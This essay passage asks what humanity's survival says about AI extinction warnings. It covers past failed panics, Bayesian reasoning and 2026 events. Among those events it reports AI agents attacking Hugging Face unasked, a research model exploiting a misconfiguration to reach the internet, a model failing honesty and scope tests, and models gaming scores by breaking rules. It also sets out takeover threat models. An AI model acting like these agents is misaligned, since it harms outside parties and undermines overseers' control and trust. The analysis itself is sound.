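If the disaster doesn't come, the warning may have been wrong, people may have heeded it, or they may have ignored it and been lucky. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley quoted in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, compares the pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette, which helps to separate these cases.

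Suppose a man thinks it equally likely that a revolver is empty and that it has a bullet in one of its six chambers. If he puts the gun down, staying alive teaches him nothing about it. If he spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger, then each time he survives he should multiply the odds that the gun is loaded by 5/6. After *n* pulls,

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{5}{6}\right)^n$$

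| Pulls survived | Chance that the gun is loaded |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 6 | 25% |
| 20 | 2.5% |

Survival counts against a conditional warning only if people did what the speaker warned against, and even then it counts for little if she claimed a modest risk. A speaker who claims a 90 per cent chance of disaster risks more of her reputation. If people ignore her and survive, the odds that she was right, as against there being no danger, fall to a tenth of what they were.

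The man could also open the cylinder and look. For a real warning, that means examining the process that is supposed to cause the disaster. So a listener can check whether people did what the warning asked, whether there is evidence for the process, and whether the speaker said in advance what signs would show the danger growing or receding.

### A century of failed panics

Sceptics think AI warnings belong to a series with a very poor record. Ben Landau-Taylor, in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, starts the series after the First World War, when politicians and writers expected the next war to destroy civilization. Fears of nuclear war, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming followed. In his account, intellectuals describe something that would end civilization if it went far enough, and popularizers then drop the qualifications. After twenty or thirty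 years most people lose interest, without anyone announcing that the catastrophe will not happen.

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls alarm about AI the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong. As an example, he cites a magazine that announced in 1964 that the world had entered an age of famine. He makes an exception for nuclear war, which he thinks did threaten humanity's existence.

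The first check divides the series into different kinds of case:

| Warning | Did people do what it asked? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stanley Baldwin, 1932: bombing in the next war will wipe out European civilization | No, countries kept their bombers and went to war | About 7 per cent of Europe's people died, but civilization survived |
| Paul Ehrlich, 1968: overpopulation will cause mass starvation in the 1970s | Mostly not, and the population has more than doubled | Food became more abundant |
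| Pollution will make the world uninhabitable | Largely, in rich countries | Smog and acid rain mostly disappeared there |
| Nuclear war could end civilization | Partly, by dismantling many weapons | No nuclear war so far |

People mostly ignored Baldwin and Ehrlich, and the disasters they described did not follow, so they were wrong. The warnings about pollution are more like Micah's. Landau-Taylor counts them as failures and credits industry with solving the problem, but he also writes that most wealthy countries made the clean-up compulsory in the 1970s. Those warnings exaggerated the danger, but the problem was real and governments acted on it.

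A list of past extinction warnings can contain only ones that did not come true, because nobody would survive to record the others. This only slightly weakens the sceptics' argument from past warnings, since most of their examples are predicted famines and wars that would have left survivors.

The record of earlier panics is a fair reason to begin with doubt. Lewis can cite it to put the burden of proof on the people predicting disaster, much as Jeremiah cited earlier prophets to put it on Hananiah. Landau-Taylor, though, accepts that technology's power to destroy keeps growing, and says people should judge each prediction on its technical merits.

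### Can anything count against an extinction warning?

Landau-Taylor also accuses the most careful forecasters of discussing only possible scenarios, so they are "never publicly proven wrong". When critics read the title *AI 2027* as a predicted date, Kokotajlo and his co-authors replied that 2027 was only the most likely year and that their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. Yudkowsky deliberately avoids giving dates.

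In his resignation post, Coxon wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade" (quoted in thinkbigpicture's *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers*, 2026). If humanity survives to 2031, many people will say he was wrong, but his claim may still have been true, because it was about what his colleagues believed could happen.

Landau-Taylor is right that survival will rarely refute these warnings. Survival cannot refute "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" unless someone builds it. But the argument behind the title has several steps: AI systems acquire aims their makers did not intend, the makers fail to notice or correct this, and a strong enough system then defeats every attempt to stop it. Researchers can find evidence for or against at least the first two steps before any disaster.

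False alarms about earlier AI are also relevant. A blogger recalls in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) that the people now at Anthropic worried in 2019 about GPT-2, a language model that seems quaint today, but allows that "maybe they're right this time". OpenAI, where Anthropic's founders then worked, at first held back the full model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released the model later that year, and no flood of fake news followed. This is a reason to doubt Anthropic's sense of how close a danger is. It is little evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence, because the fear in 2019 was about people misusing a weak model.

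### Evidence and signs in 2026

Events in 2026 support the early steps of the argument. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to, and in September one of its research models exploited a misconfiguration to reach the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. In November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models were harder to control, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

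There is also evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI, Ortutay reports.

The last step still rests on argument, because people regained control after each of these incidents. The incidents also have a less alarming explanation. Engineers train a model to earn a high score, and if the score doesn't capture everything they want, the model may learn to earn it by breaking rules. This is still misalignment, but better scoring might correct some of it.

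OpenAI had named some signs in advance in a framework that sets levels of dangerous capability. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity and was the company's first public model to reach "high" for self-improvement. These levels measure what a model can do, so a model could reach all of them and still follow instructions.

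Amodei's fear that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months also has a date, between March and September 2027. If companies keep building stronger agents without better safeguards and nothing close to this happens by then, his account of the danger should become somewhat less credible. If they improve their safeguards first, the absence of a takeover will be hard to interpret.

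People who warn of extinction could make their warnings easier to judge by stating what would reassure them. For example, they might be reassured if several generations of stronger models stayed within their instructions in tests designed by outsiders.

### What companies and governments did

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons, the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the critical level in cybersecurity. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that some commenters suspected the pause was marketing, or an excuse for training that had gone badly, and notes that outsiders can hardly tell whether they were right.

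In late September OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, then resumed on 1 October with the models' internet access cut off. It also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model had not been good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Less than two months later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company may have fixed the fault, but a model that passes its tests may still misbehave in situations the tests didn't cover.

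Anthropic released new versions of its best models in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), and then delayed the training of the next one. It moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety work. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, so the delay evidently did not frighten investors much, though other news may have moved the price.

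President Trump rejected an AI slowdown two days after Amodei's September essay, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). In his view, all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). He sees AI as a contest with China, and his allies consider the warnings overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). By Jeremiah's test, Trump has the burden of proof because he is the one promising peace.

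Later that month Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord that relies on internal and external auditors to assess safety. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. The White House and China also agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, but says it is unclear what Congress will do. Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Giella thinks AI is one of the few subjects on which he might have to reconsider (*What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026).

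### Does this count as heeding?

The answer depends on which warning is in question, because the speakers asked for different things:

| Warning | What it asked for | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | All leading companies stop together for at least six months | Partial pauses by single companies, the longest planned for at least six weeks |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Nobody builds superintelligence with present methods | Companies continue, and a US bill to ban it has not passed |
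| "Pacing the Frontier" | Governments develop the means to slow AI down | A voluntary accord and a hotline with China |
| Christiano | Better alignment before superintelligence | More staff and stricter rules, alongside more capable models |

The milder requests have received a partial response, but there has been no binding response to the demand for a ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar, who is proposing the ban with Sanders, answered Amodei's essay by writing that "laws are better" than blog posts. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even the best practice at Anthropic "still woefully inadequate".

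In its public statements, OpenAI has come closest to accepting the strongest warnings. Its *People must remain in control of the future* says the company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control. It proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, but according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, it doesn't specify the first limit, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

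How much the warnings influenced these decisions is also uncertain. OpenAI attributed its August pause to an attack and a test result, and Hezekiah also had a reason to act besides the warning, since an army was outside his city. The response to Coxon's post is easier to trace. At least 22 elected leaders answered it within a day by calling for regulation, but by December those calls had not produced a federal law.

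Nobody has built superintelligence, so nobody has tested a warning about what it would do. Humanity's survival through 2026 is no evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's warning, and it isn't evidence that the pauses saved anyone. It is slight evidence against the view that the models of 2026 would already be fatal.

### Wanting to be proved right

A successful warning can damage the speaker's reputation. In a rabbinic legend quoted by Scriptural Mormonism (2016), God sent Jonah to announce the destruction of Jerusalem before sending him to Nineveh. The people of Jerusalem repented, God spared them, and they called Jonah a false prophet. The Bible scholar Jeffrey Tigay, in an extract in Sefaria's *Jonah*, says that in the oldest Jewish interpretation of the book, Jonah fled to protect his credibility.

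A Religion News Service column argues that Jonah was so upset when Nineveh survived because its destruction would have proved him a true prophet, and that even true prophets secretly want their worst predictions to come true.

Each incident makes people who warn about AI look wiser, and ten quiet years would make them look foolish, even if their own efforts had kept those years quiet. They may be tempted to treat every rogue agent as confirmation and every uneventful release as irrelevant. Sceptics have the opposite temptation. If both sides say in advance which events would support or weaken the warning, neither can choose afterwards which ones count.

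When Hananiah promised peace, Jeremiah answered "Amen" and said he hoped God would make it come true (Jeremiah 28:6), but he did not change his advice to submit to Babylon.
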